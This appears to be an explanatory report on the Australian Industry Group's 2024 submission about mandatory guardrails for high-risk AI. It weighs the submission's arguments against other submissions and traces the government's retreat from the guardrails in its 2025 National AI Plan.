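# The Australian Industry Group's 2024 submission on an economy-wide AI Act

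## What did the Australian government propose in 2024?

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory duties, which it called guardrails, for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence in high-risk settings. It set out three legal routes for imposing them and asked for comment. One was a new AI Act for the whole economy. The Australian Industry Group, a national employer association usually called Ai Group (the "Ai" does not stand for artificial intelligence), replied on 4 October 2024, the last day of the consultation. Its seven-page *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) recommended a blend of the other two routes. The government dropped the guardrails in December 2025.

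The Australian Industry Group (Ai Group) goes back to 1873, when employers in the iron trades formed an association after a general strike over the eight-hour day. It took its present form through a merger in 1998. On its website, Ai Group says it represents the interests of more than 60,000 businesses, in fields from manufacturing and construction to defence and care. Its formal membership is far smaller, and as a registered employer organisation it must report that number to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. The Commission's *Financial Report for the year ended 30 June 2025* (2025) lists 2,909 members in June 2024, three months before the submission. The Commission's copy of *The Australian Industry Group's annual return of information* (2026) lists 2,672 at the end of 2025.

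The Australian Industry Group (Ai Group) works mainly on workplace relations. It appears before the Fair Work Commission and runs a telephone line for members with questions about employing people. It also lobbies governments on safety, training, trade, tax and regulation in general.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR), the federal department for industry policy, ran the consultation. On the cover of its proposals paper, the department described its purpose as helping to build a "productive, resilient and sustainable economy". DISR was also funding centres to help small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) adopt AI, and it presented the guardrails partly as a way to speed up adoption, which Australians' distrust of AI was slowing.

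### From the first consultation to the proposals paper

The guardrails grew out of an earlier discussion paper. The government consulted on that paper from 1 June to 4 August 2023, according to a catalogue entry for its *Safe and responsible AI in Australia consultation*. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources concluded from more than 500 submissions that existing rules did not fully address the risks of AI, and said it wanted to leave low-risk uses largely unrestricted.

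That conclusion appeared in an interim response on 17 January 2024. The law firm Mallesons noted in *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* that the government had by then decided to regulate, but had not decided whether to amend existing laws or take another approach. The Tech Council, an industry body, welcomed the clarity. iTnews reported in *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI* that the opposition's communications spokesman, David Coleman, called the response "a vanilla booklet" and complained that it had no timetable.

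A temporary expert group then advised the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) on the options. It first met on 2 February 2024, and its term ran until 30 June. The minister for industry and science, Ed Husic, named its twelve members in DISR's *New artificial intelligence expert group*. Most were academics in law or computing, and none was listed as representing employers or unions. The public consultation was therefore the obvious way for organisations like Ai Group to contribute.

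The consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, and 275 submissions had been published by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). In *EXPERT REACTION*, Scimex's collection of comments from researchers, University of Queensland psychologist Michael Noetel objected that a month put civil society at a disadvantage against well-funded technology companies. The government also released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard on the day the consultation opened, so that businesses could begin similar practices before any law required them to.

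### What counted as high-risk

*Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a proposals paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defined high-risk AI in two ways, depending on whether the system's uses were foreseeable.

Where the use was known or foreseeable, an organisation would have to weigh the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
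- a person's legal position or reputation, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, environment and rule of law at large

It would then have to judge how severe and widespread the harm could be, given its likelihood and any existing measures to reduce it. The EU had instead listed high-risk uses in its AI Act, and Canada had drafted its own list. DISR preferred principles because a list might catch harmless systems, but it asked whether respondents would rather have a list.

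Several of the government's examples concerned employment. Software that decides from a CV whether someone is suitable for a job would be high-risk. An automated rostering system could be high-risk if, for example, it ignored an employee's caring duties. A system that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably would not be.

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which people can use or adapt for many different tasks, needed separate treatment because nobody can list their uses in advance. DISR was not quite consistent about which of these models to cover. It introduced the category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable GPAI models", then proposed to apply the guardrails to every GPAI model, while also asking whether a threshold would be better. The threshold could be based on computing power, at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, or on the advice of a scientific panel. DISR also asked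 whether some models should face only some of the guardrails. It left open how far the guardrails would apply to an ordinary business using a general chatbot for low-risk work.

### The ten guardrails

DISR divided the duties according to control between developers, who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications, and deployers, who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. One organisation could be both. A company that trained a model can test it and knows what data it was trained on, while a company that buys access usually can't test the model and doesn't know its training data, but does know what it is using the model for.

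| Guardrail | Developer's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish governance policies, responsibilities and a plan for complying; document staff training | Publish an accountability process, including who oversees the system in use |
| 2. Risk management | Assess risks and reduce them; for GPAI, manage flaws inherent in the model | Follow the developer's instructions; manage the risks of its own use |
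| 3. Data governance | Check the quality and origin of training and test data; keep it secure | Do the same for any data it adds |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test performance before release; for GPAI, probe for dangerous capabilities; refine the system afterwards | Watch the system in operation for new risks |
| 5. Human oversight | Build the system so that people can understand it and step in | Train the people who oversee it |
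| 6. Telling people | Build in labels for AI-generated content where technically feasible | Tell people when AI makes decisions about them or is talking to them; try to label AI content |
| 7. Ways to object | No separate duty | Set up an internal route for complaints |
| 8. Openness along the supply chain | Tell deployers what the system can do, its limits and its risks | Tell the developer about incidents and new risks |
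| 9. Record keeping | Keep technical records of data, design, training and testing | Keep records of deployment and use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show compliance before deployment | A new assessment may be necessary after retraining or significant changes |

Under the last guardrail, the developer, an outside assessor or a government body would check that the system met the other nine before it went on the market, and would repeat the check periodically. Developers of the largest general-purpose AI models with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have to disclose their training runs to the government.

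DISR proposed no exemption for small firms. It conceded that record keeping could be a major burden on SMEs, suggested that they might file less detailed documents, as in the EU, and asked for other ideas.

### Three ways to make them law

All three options were ways of making the guardrails mandatory. DISR discussed the status quo separately from these options and expected it to leave gaps, because many Australian laws bind the business that uses an AI system and not the company that built it, and most of them respond to harm after it has happened. The department planned to keep clarifying consumer, privacy and other existing laws whichever option the government chose, so respondents who picked Option 1 were supporting the addition of new AI duties to existing laws.

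Under Option 1, the domain-specific approach, Parliament would pass a series of amendments to existing laws. Each department would review the laws it administered and add any missing guardrails, which the existing regulators would enforce. Businesses already know these laws and regulators, and a firm working in a single sector would be less likely to face duplicate rules. The government could also learn as it went. But DISR expected the option to make existing inconsistencies worse. Regulators might define AI differently, or delay the work because they lacked money or technical skill. Checks before a product reached the market would be possible only where the existing regime allowed them, as the one for medicines and medical devices does. Companies working across several sectors would face inconsistent rules. DISR thought Option 1 might need parts of Option 2 or Option 3 added to it, so it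 had already contemplated the kind of mixture a respondent might request.

Option 2, the framework approach, would begin with one Act defining high-risk AI and the guardrails. The Act would bind nobody until Parliament amended other laws to refer to it. Existing regulators would then enforce its provisions with their existing penalties. Regulators could also refer to the framework in non-binding guidance. DISR's precedent was the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains standard investigation and enforcement powers that other laws can apply. Departments would have to adopt the common definitions unless they had compelling policy reasons not to. The advantage over Option 1 was shared terminology, which would help companies that answer to several regulators and make differences between laws harder to exploit. But each guardrail would apply only within the scope of the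 law that adopted it, so duties might not cover developers, as under Option 1. Departments would also have to coordinate their reforms, which takes time.

Option 3, the whole-of-economy approach, was the AI Act. Parliament would put definitions, duties and means of enforcement into one statute that applied directly to developers and deployers. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce it where existing regimes left gaps. DISR modelled the option on a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would exempt sectors with equivalent rules. In the Australian version, a sector's own law could also take precedence where it met or exceeded the Act's standard. DISR said this option would cover developers fully, make enforcement consistent and let the regulator build up expertise. The drawbacks it listed were duplicate obligations,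 harder coordination between regulators, and the time and money needed to equip the AI regulator.

DISR did not name a preferred option, but its analysis leaned towards Option 3, the AI Act. It wrote that this option would bring greater consistency than the other two, and it qualified the first two of those drawbacks with "unless mitigated through good legislative design". The weaknesses of Options 1 and 2 were harder to fix through drafting, because both options depended on the scope of laws that Parliament had written for other purposes.

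### A worked example

A hypothetical manufacturer with 40 staff buys an AI tool that reads job applications and decides who gets an interview. DISR gives a very similar example of a high-risk system. The manufacturer is the deployer, and the software company that sold it the tool is the developer. If that company built the tool on somebody else's general-purpose model, the model's maker also has developer duties.

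Once the guardrails were fully in force, the manufacturer would publish who is responsible for the tool and train that person to recognise its mistakes. It would tell applicants that AI was deciding on their applications, give them a way to complain, keep records and report problems to the supplier. The supplier would have the more technical duties of checking the training data, testing whether the tool marks down women or older applicants, documenting the results and completing a conformity assessment before the sale. If the manufacturer then retrained the tool on its own past hiring decisions, it would have to vet that data and might become a developer itself. DISR asked respondents how to distinguish developers from companies that use their tools.

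Under Option 1, the outcome would depend on which laws Parliament amended, and DISR did not specify which would contain the rules on hiring. If Parliament amended the Fair Work Act, the main federal employment statute, the Fair Work Ombudsman would presumably enforce the new duties against the manufacturer. But employment law governs employers, not software suppliers, and does not provide for inspecting software before sale, so many of the developer's duties in the table could go unenforced. A supplier that also sold a version for screening loan applicants might face differently worded rules from a financial regulator.

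Option 2 would remove the difference in wording by applying the same definition of high-risk and the same ten guardrails to hiring and lending software, once Parliament had amended both employment and financial law to refer to them. The manufacturer would have no new duties until the employment amendment passed. After that, the same regulator would enforce those duties with the same penalties as under Option 1, and the supplier could still fall outside the regulator's reach.

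Under Option 3, the AI Act would impose duties directly on both companies. The AI regulator could pursue the supplier for selling an untested tool, while existing bodies would still handle discrimination complaints against the manufacturer. The manufacturer might have to answer to two regulators about the same software, unless Parliament exempted hiring because employment law already had equivalent safeguards.

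A 40-person firm that deploys an AI tool would have much the same tasks under each option, but the help it could count on would differ. The firm can manage the tool's risks only if it knows what the tool does badly. Option 3 would legally require the supplier to tell it, while under the other two options the firm might have to negotiate for that information in the purchase contract.

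## What did the Australian Industry Group ask for, and how strong was its case?

Ai Group wrote two sentences on the choice of law. It recommended "a blend of Option 1 and Option 2", which would combine sector-by-sector amendments with a framework law supplying common definitions. It said a framework would make reform somewhat more consistent and efficient, but that some domains, "Workplace Relations in particular", needed a specific approach "to avoid unintended consequences".

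Ai Group's seven-page submission does not mention Option 3, the AI Act. Ai Group presumably didn't want an Act, since it chose the other two options, but it gave no reason for rejecting one. Any argument against an Act has to be inferred from what it wrote on other subjects. Ai Group wanted at least part of Option 2, which also requires a new statute, so the common description of the submission as support for Option 1 alone is wrong.

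The submission didn't explain how the blend would work. It most likely meant a framework law for most of the economy and separate rules for employment. DISR's Option 2 already allowed exceptions for compelling policy reasons, so the blend may amount to Option 2 with a workplace exception decided in advance.

### What Ai Group accepted

Ai Group did not oppose mandatory guardrails. It commented separately on eight of the ten proposed guardrails and endorsed the purpose of each, usually while asking for something simpler for small and medium-sized enterprises. It called a risk management process "critical" and asked the government for templates. It agreed that organisations should publish who is accountable for their AI, provided the duty could scale with firm size. It supported checks on training data, with guidance on bias that a small firm could follow. It also proposed a government certification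 program for organisations that complied, with tiers based on company size.

The Australian Industry Group supported defining high-risk AI by principles, and asked for case studies showing how the principles would apply. It found the inclusion of general-purpose AI models "understandable", but wanted clearer indicators, because a model might be used in several industries and still be able to do very little.

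Some of Ai Group's comments would have narrowed the guardrails. It wanted transparency rules to differ between domains and thought they might not suit emergencies. It described a right to challenge AI decisions as important "in circumstances where there is no human oversight". Guardrail 5 would require human oversight of every high-risk system, so on a literal reading hardly any decision would be open to challenge. The submission's next sentence recommends complaint channels without repeating that limit, so the limit may be unintended. Ai Group made no separate comment on guardrail 5.

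### The workplace argument

Ai Group described workplace regulation as "already exceptionally prescriptive and complicated". It listed federal, state and territory laws on subjects including minimum conditions, discrimination, safety, surveillance, labour hire and workers' compensation. Awards, which set minimum pay and conditions for an industry or occupation, and enterprise agreements add to these laws. Ai Group wrote that these rights and obligations depend on one another and usually reflect a careful balance between employers and workers. It suggested that a new duty might upset that balance, but gave no example of a guardrail that would.

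Ai Group had made the argument at greater length four months earlier, to a parliamentary committee studying automated decisions at work. Its *Inquiry into the Digital Transformation of Workplaces* (2024) concluded that the workplace relations system needed no change "nor the imposition of any guardrails", except to make it more flexible. It argued that existing protections apply whatever technology an employer uses. Employers must consult staff about change and pay redundancy. Unfair dismissal law requires a fair reason and a fair process, so a manager who relies on evidence from an AI tool must still give the employee a chance to respond. These laws had continued to work as personal computers, email and the internet arrived, and Ai Group expected the same with AI.

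In June, Ai Group wanted no new guardrails for workplaces, which suggests what it might have meant by "a specific approach" in October. If it still held that view, its blend would have exempted some of the government's main examples of high-risk AI, including software that screens CVs. It is unclear from the October submission whether Ai Group's view had changed.

The comparison with email works fairly well for dismissals, where the employee knows about the decision and can contest it, but less well for hiring. An applicant rejected by a tool may never learn that software was involved, and discrimination law is of little use to someone who has no reason to suspect discrimination. Ai Group expected problems to come from individuals misusing AI, not from ordinary business use. It also suggested that AI could reduce bias in recruitment, for example by disregarding career breaks. That may be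 true of some tools, but somebody has to test them to find out, as guardrail 4 would have required.

The June submission also contains an argument that weakens Ai Group's case against an AI Act. Ai Group wanted the government to build or accredit an AI payroll tool, guarantee that its results complied with the law, and protect employers who relied on it in good faith. Without accreditation and guarantees, it warned, such software would "exacerbate errors and magnify the effects of these errors across workforces". Employers can't easily check the software they buy. A manufacturer buying a hiring tool has the same problem, which the supplier's duties under the guardrails would have eased. An AI Act was the option most likely to cover suppliers, so many of Ai Group's members, as buyers of software, might have been better off with one.

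In October, Ai Group also reported that 15% of businesses expected AI to cause a net increase in their headcount, 62% expected no net change and 23% expected a net decrease. The figures come from the survey behind Ai Group's *The digital and AI revolution, jobs and skills* (2024). In early 2024, 251 businesses completed the survey, about half of them manufacturers. Ai Group stressed that most firms expected no change, but among the rest, more expected a decrease than an increase. The percentages count firms, not jobs, so a large company's cuts count the same as a small company's hiring. None of the guardrails would have restricted job cuts, so the survey has little bearing on which law the government should have chosen.

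### Costs for small firms

Much of the submission concerns SMEs. Ai Group listed four costs:

- **Compliance spending.** Firms might have to hire compliance officers or consultants, with money they would otherwise spend on research or expansion.
- **Competitive disadvantage.** Larger companies could absorb the work more easily.
- **Barriers to entry.** New firms might struggle to bring AI products to market.
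- **Disruption.** Changing business processes to comply could interrupt the supply of goods and services.

All of this is plausible, and DISR shared the concern about record keeping. But the submission gave no indication of scale. It included no cost estimate, for a typical firm or for the economy, and no example from a member.

When Ai Group surveyed businesses about what was holding them back from doing more with AI, 63% named a poor understanding of the opportunities, and many named a lack of skills among staff or leaders. Few mentioned regulation or risk. This suggests that the main obstacles to adoption in early 2024 were gaps in understanding and skills, but it is weak evidence about the proposed guardrails, because firms could not report the burden of rules that did not exist.

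The guardrails might also have affected relatively few SMEs. The Human Technology Institute (2024), a research institute at the University of Technology Sydney, expected them not to apply to many everyday uses of AI by SMEs, such as data entry, fraud detection and marketing automation. The costs would have fallen mainly on small firms that build high-risk systems or use them to make important decisions about people. These costs could have been serious for small developers, because testing and documenting a system costs roughly the same however many customers it has. Ai Group's point about barriers to entry is therefore probably the best of the four.

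Ai Group set four benefits against these costs. Compliance could earn the trust of customers and investors, improve a firm's risk management, help it meet foreign standards and give it an advantage over firms that had not adopted the guardrails. That last benefit would mostly disappear once the guardrails became mandatory, because competitors selling the same high-risk product would have to comply too.

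Ai Group left out the small firms affected by AI decisions. The Human Technology Institute gave the hypothetical example of a bank whose credit-scoring tool is accurate for companies with turnover above $10 million but often wrong about smaller ones. The bank uses it to refuse credit to a small business, which loses a lot of money. Proper testing under guardrail 4 could have exposed the fault before the bank used the tool.

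Ai Group asked for grants or subsidies, templates and checklists, a phased introduction and a task force to consult SMEs, all to reduce the costs. The government could have provided these under any of the three options. Most of the costs would also have been similar under each, because deployers would have much the same tasks whichever statute imposed them. Ai Group made a reasonable case for public help and lighter paperwork, but not for preferring its blend to an AI Act.

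Ai Group's two main principles are also in some tension, because it wanted duties to reflect both risk and the size of the firm. A ten-person company can sell a hiring tool that rejects as many applicants as a large company's tool. Simpler forms for that company would do little harm, but less testing would leave applicants with less protection.

### Trade secrets and long contracts

Ai Group was more specific about suppliers and customers. It objected that continuing duties to monitor an AI system would tie two companies together for longer than a sale normally warrants, and that this could discourage SMEs from building AI at all. For example, a five-person company that sells a hiring tool to 40 employers would have to handle fault reports from all of them and keep improving the product, perhaps for years after the last payment. A large supplier is more likely to have a support team already.

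The objection to this duty is fair, but an AI system's performance can change after release. The customer is often the first to notice, and only the supplier can fix the model. Ai Group didn't suggest who else should do this work or how long the duty should last.

Ai Group also worried that sharing test results and performance data might reveal proprietary information to competitors or expose customers' personal data. Its remedies included standard confidentiality agreements, anonymised data and simpler reporting forms. DISR had anticipated part of this concern in guardrail 8, which would require the information developers give to deployers to take account of the need to protect trade secrets. Ai Group did not mention that safeguard. Anonymising data would help only with privacy, since test results without customers' names still show how well the product performed.

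Ai Group also proposed that the government set up a central repository where companies would report and share test results and significant incidents. It thought this would reduce the burden on individual companies, and it might, if companies could use each other's tests instead of repeating them. But a shared repository would probably put commercial secrets at more risk than disclosure to a single customer would, and the submission doesn't say who could use it.

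Unlike most of the costs on the SME list, these costs depend on the choice of law. Because Options 1 and 2 might not reach many developers, a software supplier could expect to do less monitoring and disclosure under Ai Group's blend than under an AI Act. Ai Group didn't make this argument, perhaps because it is awkward. The saving would come from leaving duties unenforced, and the supplier's customers, many of them SMEs, would have to manage without the information.

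### Grades of risk and foreign rules

Ai Group criticised treating AI risk as "a binary proposition with all consequences equally catastrophic". It offered Australia's fire danger ratings as a better model. These ratings divide the danger into levels, with advice on what to do at each one.

The criticism is partly right, because under the government's proposal a system just above the high-risk threshold would be subject to ten guardrails and one just below it to none. But DISR did take severity into account in deciding what was high-risk, and organisations would then choose safeguards in proportion to each risk. Ai Group did not propose its own levels of risk or say which duties should apply at each.

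The Australian Industry Group praised the fire ratings for being "nationally consistent", which seems inconsistent with its request for special treatment of particular domains. A common scale for AI risk would need a common definition. A framework law or an AI Act could provide one, but separate amendments under Option 1 would make a common definition hard to achieve.

Its section on international alignment has a similar weakness. Ai Group argued that harmonised rules would help data move across borders, attract investment and spare companies conflicting obligations, but it named no country or standard that Australia should follow. DISR thought an AI Act would fit better with the approaches of the EU and Canada, although it noted that Option 1 resembled the policy of the British government that had lost office in July 2024. Alignment could therefore support either position, depending on which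 country Australia follows, and it has more to do with the content of the duties than the type of statute.

### The submissions that wanted an Act

Some of the support for an AI Act came from business. KPMG Australia (2024), the professional services firm, had favoured a framework approach but changed its mind because the technology was advancing so quickly. It argued that organisations already faced too many guidelines, frameworks and toolkits, and that one Act with a lead regulator would give them clear and consistent expectations. Australian companies with clients or data in the EU already had to comply with the EU's AI Act, so a similar Australian law would save them work. KPMG audits and advises companies, so it might expect to earn money from new compliance rules, but it also builds and uses AI and would have had to follow the rules itself.

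The consumer organisation CHOICE made much the same argument in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), saying that a well-designed Act would "centralise and simplify" the rules for businesses. It called Option 1 "insufficient and inefficient" because consumers would be protected in some markets but not others while Parliament worked through the amendments. It also questioned the government's use of the Regulatory Powers Act as a precedent for Option 2, because that Act made existing laws more consistent, whereas CHOICE thought AI required new ones. It preferred the approach taken for medicines, civil aviation and gene technology, each of which has its own Act.

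In a CHOICE survey of 1,058 households in early 2024, 78% agreed that businesses should have to ensure an AI system is fair and safe before releasing it. Option 1 could not have introduced such pre-release checks in every sector.

The Australian Academy of Science (2024) supported an Act because developers needed consistent rules across the economy, but it warned that an Act would take the longest to implement and called the delay "a substantial risk". DISR had suggested instead that amending laws one at a time might be slower. Ai Group could have used the Academy's point against Option 3, but it made no argument about speed. Science and Technology Australia (2024) also wanted an Act, to give research and industry more certainty. The think tank Per Capita supported one too in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024).

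The Human Technology Institute belongs only partly on this side. It rejected piecemeal reform but thought either Option 2 or Option 3 would be suitable if carefully drafted, so it could have accepted a large part of Ai Group's blend. KPMG also sponsors the Institute as an "Anchor Partner", so the two are not wholly independent.

KPMG conceded that an Act could duplicate existing obligations, and said the government could also consider Option 2. Its point about duplication was the most direct challenge to Ai Group, which had itself complained of complexity. Ai Group's submission only partly answers it. Ai Group asked the government to align the guardrails with existing duties on data and record keeping, but its description of workplace law suggests that another statute would add to the complexity. ASIC, the companies regulator, argued more directly for less overlap in *Introducing mandatory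 guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), where it preferred Options 1 and 2.

The route that would produce less duplication depends on whether a business works in one sector or several. Ai Group has both kinds of members and did not distinguish between them. Its blend would avoid some of the inconsistency that worried KPMG, because a framework law also supplies one set of definitions. But each exception would reintroduce some inconsistency, and an exception for workplaces would affect nearly every employer.

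An Act could have included special rules for workplaces too. In its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), the communications consumer body ACCAN supported an Act as a "default baseline", with rules for particular domains where necessary. DISR's version of an Act would not have let weaker employment rules displace the general ones. Under Ai Group's blend, however, the department responsible for employment law could argue for a lower standard, or for no guardrails at all if it shared the view Ai Group had expressed in June.

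## Did the submission influence the government's retreat in 2025?

The submission probably had little influence. The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 and imposed none of the ten guardrails, a bigger retreat than Ai Group had requested fourteen months earlier. By then Australia had a new industry minister, and the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended pausing work on the guardrails. No known official document credits Ai Group with any part in the decision.

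### What the National AI Plan decided

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) states that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". Existing regulators would keep responsibility for AI harms in their own fields and report any gaps in the law to a new AI Safety Institute. The institute, set up with $29.9 million, would test new AI systems and advise ministers and regulators. Businesses would get voluntary guidance.

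The Plan doesn't mention the guardrails proposal, so it gives no reason for abandoning it. Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and innovation, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, launched the Plan. In their media release, *National AI Plan*, they promised "a careful balance between innovation and protection" but didn't mention the guardrails either. The law firm MinterEllison told its clients in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that there would be no standalone AI Act and that the guardrails would not become mandatory.

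The government justified relying on existing laws by calling them strong and "largely technology-neutral", meaning that most of them regulate conduct whatever tool someone uses. It argued that this approach drew on regulators' expertise and let it respond quickly to particular harms. It also cited a Treasury review, which had found that Australians have the same consumer protections for AI products as for traditional ones. The government also emphasised investment. Companies had announced plans for Australian data centres that could grow to more than $100 billion, and it wanted to give investors "confidence and certainty".

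### How the Plan compared with the submission

Ai Group had asked the government to impose the guardrails through a mix of existing laws and a framework law. The Plan contained no framework law and added no guardrails to existing laws. It was closer to the status quo, which the department had rejected in 2024, than to Option 1.

Small firms got some of the help that Ai Group had sought. The government's National AI Centre, which promotes the use of AI in industry, had published guidance with editable policy templates in October 2025 and was planning a website to bring guidance and training together. This is weak evidence of influence, because the department was already funding help for small firms before Ai Group asked for it.

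On workplaces, the Plan went against Ai Group, which had wanted workplace relations rules left alone or made more flexible. The government promised to analyse whether those rules were responsive to the risks of AI. It wrote that workers and unions "must have a strong voice" in how employers adopt AI, supported consultation and "co-design" with workers, and wanted employers to be open about how algorithmic tools manage their staff's performance. Workplace relations is Ai Group's main business, so if the group had had much influence on the Plan, that influence would most likely have appeared here. For the opposition, O'Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025) complained in *Tim Ayres' Early Christmas Present for the Unions* that the Plan was "written by unions, for unions".

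### The evidence for influence

The best evidence that the consultation mattered comes from a secondary source. In *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan*, Dogan Kosterit (2026), a doctoral student at Purdue University, wrote that the government decided not to proceed "at this time" after a consultation in which industry warned that the guardrails could hinder productivity and innovation. Ai Group had given a warning of this kind when it listed the costs for small firms. But the paper doesn't name Ai Group or identify the document that contains the quoted words. It reports that the feedback came before the decision but doesn't show that the feedback caused it.

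Ai Group's submission was also one of more than 300 received by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, according to the department's *Published responses*. Respondents did not all agree, and KPMG, CHOICE and ACCAN were among those that wanted an AI Act.

In an Ai Group statement, chief executive Innes Willox welcomed the Plan and was pleased that the government "shares our view" that existing technology-neutral laws are robust enough to protect people from the "perceived dangers of AI". The statement shows that Ai Group and the government agreed by December 2025, but it does not show that either had persuaded the other. The submission had also taken a different view, accepting the purpose of the guardrails.

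Ai Group had a working relationship with the department. In 2025 it produced a report with the National AI Centre on how six companies were using AI. That gave it contact with officials about encouraging the use of AI, rather than regulating it.

The Plan, the ministers' release and the government's later reply to a Senate committee do not name Ai Group. Governments seldom name the lobby groups that persuade them, so the omission is only weak evidence that the submission had no influence. A stronger reason to doubt its influence is that other organisations had made the case against an AI Act in more detail.

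### Who else argued against an AI Act?

In October 2024, at least six other bodies advised the department against Option 3 or preferred another route. Three were regulators or groups of regulators, namely ASIC, the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) and the privacy and freedom of information regulator (OAIC). DP-REG brings together the regulators for competition, communications, online safety and privacy. OAIC is a member of DP-REG and also made its own submission, so the two are not independent of each other.

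The fourth was the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The other two represented business: the Australian Institute of Company Directors (2024), which has more than 53,000 members, and the Australian Financial Markets Association, in *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024).

| Body | Preferred option | View of the guardrails | Main objections to an AI Act |
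|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC | 1 or 2, with 2 more consistent | Supported making them mandatory | Overlapping regulators and harder routes to redress |
| DP-REG | 2 | No comment on their content | Technology would outpace it; duplicate enforcement |
| OAIC | 2 | Broadly supported | Duplication; public confusion about where to complain |
| Productivity Commission | Saw advantages in 1; would consider 2 | New rules only where they bring a net benefit | Overlap, and uncertainty while courts interpreted it |
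| Company directors' institute | 2 | Broadly agreed with their content | Too early; costly new regulator |
| AFMA | Leaned towards 1, after an analysis of gaps | Suitable for some important decisions if existing rules fell short | Disproportionate; bad for competitiveness |

Unlike Ai Group, all six discussed Option 3 directly and explained their objections. An official looking for arguments against an Act would have found better ones in any of these submissions.

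Some of the objections were practical. DP-REG pointed out that people might not know a company had used AI to make a decision about them, and so would not know to complain to an AI regulator. OAIC noted that guardrail 3, on data, involved privacy, copyright and critical infrastructure law, and doubted that one new regulator could master them all. These regulators also had an interest in the outcome, because Options 1 and 2 would have left the new powers with them. ASIC nevertheless conceded that an Act with its own regulator would probably close the gaps in coverage along the AI supply chain. OAIC was willing to consider an AI regulator later, once the gaps were better understood.

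The six submissions explain why the government might have rejected an AI Act, but not why it dropped the guardrails altogether. ASIC wanted the guardrails to become law, and the OAIC and the company directors' institute broadly accepted their content. If the government had followed the majority of the six, it would have chosen Option 2.

The Plan most resembles the advice of the Productivity Commission. The Commission said the government should first check whether existing rules already deal with a risk and, if they don't, try to clarify or amend them. It should consider new rules only if that fails, and only if the benefits exceed the costs. The Commission also wanted the government to compare AI with what people would otherwise use, so a self-driving car would be compared with a competent human driver, not a world without road deaths. For general-purpose AI models, it preferred to wait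 and deal with real harms as they emerged. This advice would have left little of the guardrails proposal.

### What changed in 2025

The Productivity Commission returned to the subject in August 2025, in an interim report on data and digital technology. As the law firm Allens explained in *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025), the Commission recommended AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, if the government could not adapt existing frameworks or write technology-neutral rules. It also wanted the government to pause the guardrails until reviews had found the gaps in existing law.

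Much of the coverage repeated an estimate that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over ten years. In an ABC News article, *Productivity Commission says government must pause plan for 'mandatory guardrails' on AI*, Evans (2025) reported the Commission's concern that heavy regulation could endanger that gain. To weigh the guardrails against the gain, the government would have needed to know how much of it they would prevent, which the estimate does not show. Some of the gain might come from everyday uses of AI that the guardrails would not have covered.

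Some disputed the claim that fewer rules would mean more growth. The Human Technology Institute's *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework* (2025) argues that unclear regulation delays adoption because firms hesitate to invest without lasting policy signals. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* accepts that the reviews of existing law were important but warns that waiting for them could expose people to significant harm.

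The Productivity Commission's advice is the most convincing single explanation for the retreat, because it matched what the government did and came four months before the Plan. The Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), is dated 10 December, too late to have influenced the retreat. But the Commission had expressed similar doubts in October 2024, when the government was still pursuing the guardrails, and the government was more willing to listen by August 2025.

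One likely reason for the retreat is the change of minister. Ed Husic, who had proposed the guardrails, lost the industry portfolio to Ayres in 2025. By August, the government was reportedly moving away from a dedicated AI Act, and its members of parliament were divided (Information Age, 2025). Ayres said then that the government would take its time over "an Australian approach". In September, he urged the country to "lean in" to AI and promised to be careful and precise about regulation (*Australia's AI policy vacuum*, Pearls and Irritations, 2025).

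The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had also argued for a middle course. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission to Productivity Commission interim report* quotes him as writing that "we cannot let AI rip, nor can we pretend it's not happening". That position could have justified either keeping a modest set of guardrails or dropping them.

Technology companies were also lobbying. An opinion article, Pearls and Irritations' *Australia's new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens*, cites a disclosed briefing note for a meeting that Ayres and the assistant minister had in May 2025 with Scott Farquhar, who chaired the Tech Council. The Tech Council argued that existing regulation was sufficient. That position is much closer to the Plan than Ai Group's submission was. The council put its case to the ministers in charge, but the note doesn't show that the meeting changed their minds.

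Events abroad may have contributed. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *EFA calls for urgent legislative action on AI safety* blames an earlier pause in the guardrails on a trend towards deregulation led by the United States. The group campaigns for digital rights, and its evidence of the government's motives is second-hand because it relied on a news report. But the Plan records that Australia had agreed to develop a technology deal with the United States, including joint work and investment in AI, which gave the government a reason to avoid a quarrel over regulation.

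The case for European influence is weaker. In 2024 the company directors' institute cited concerns about vague definitions and lost innovation under the EU's AI Act as a reason to wait, and AFMA warned against copying the Act. The department had used the EU as a model for parts of its proposal, so doubts about the EU's law would have undermined the case for an Australian one. But neither submission shows what ministers thought of the EU's law in 2025.

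### How Ai Group's position hardened

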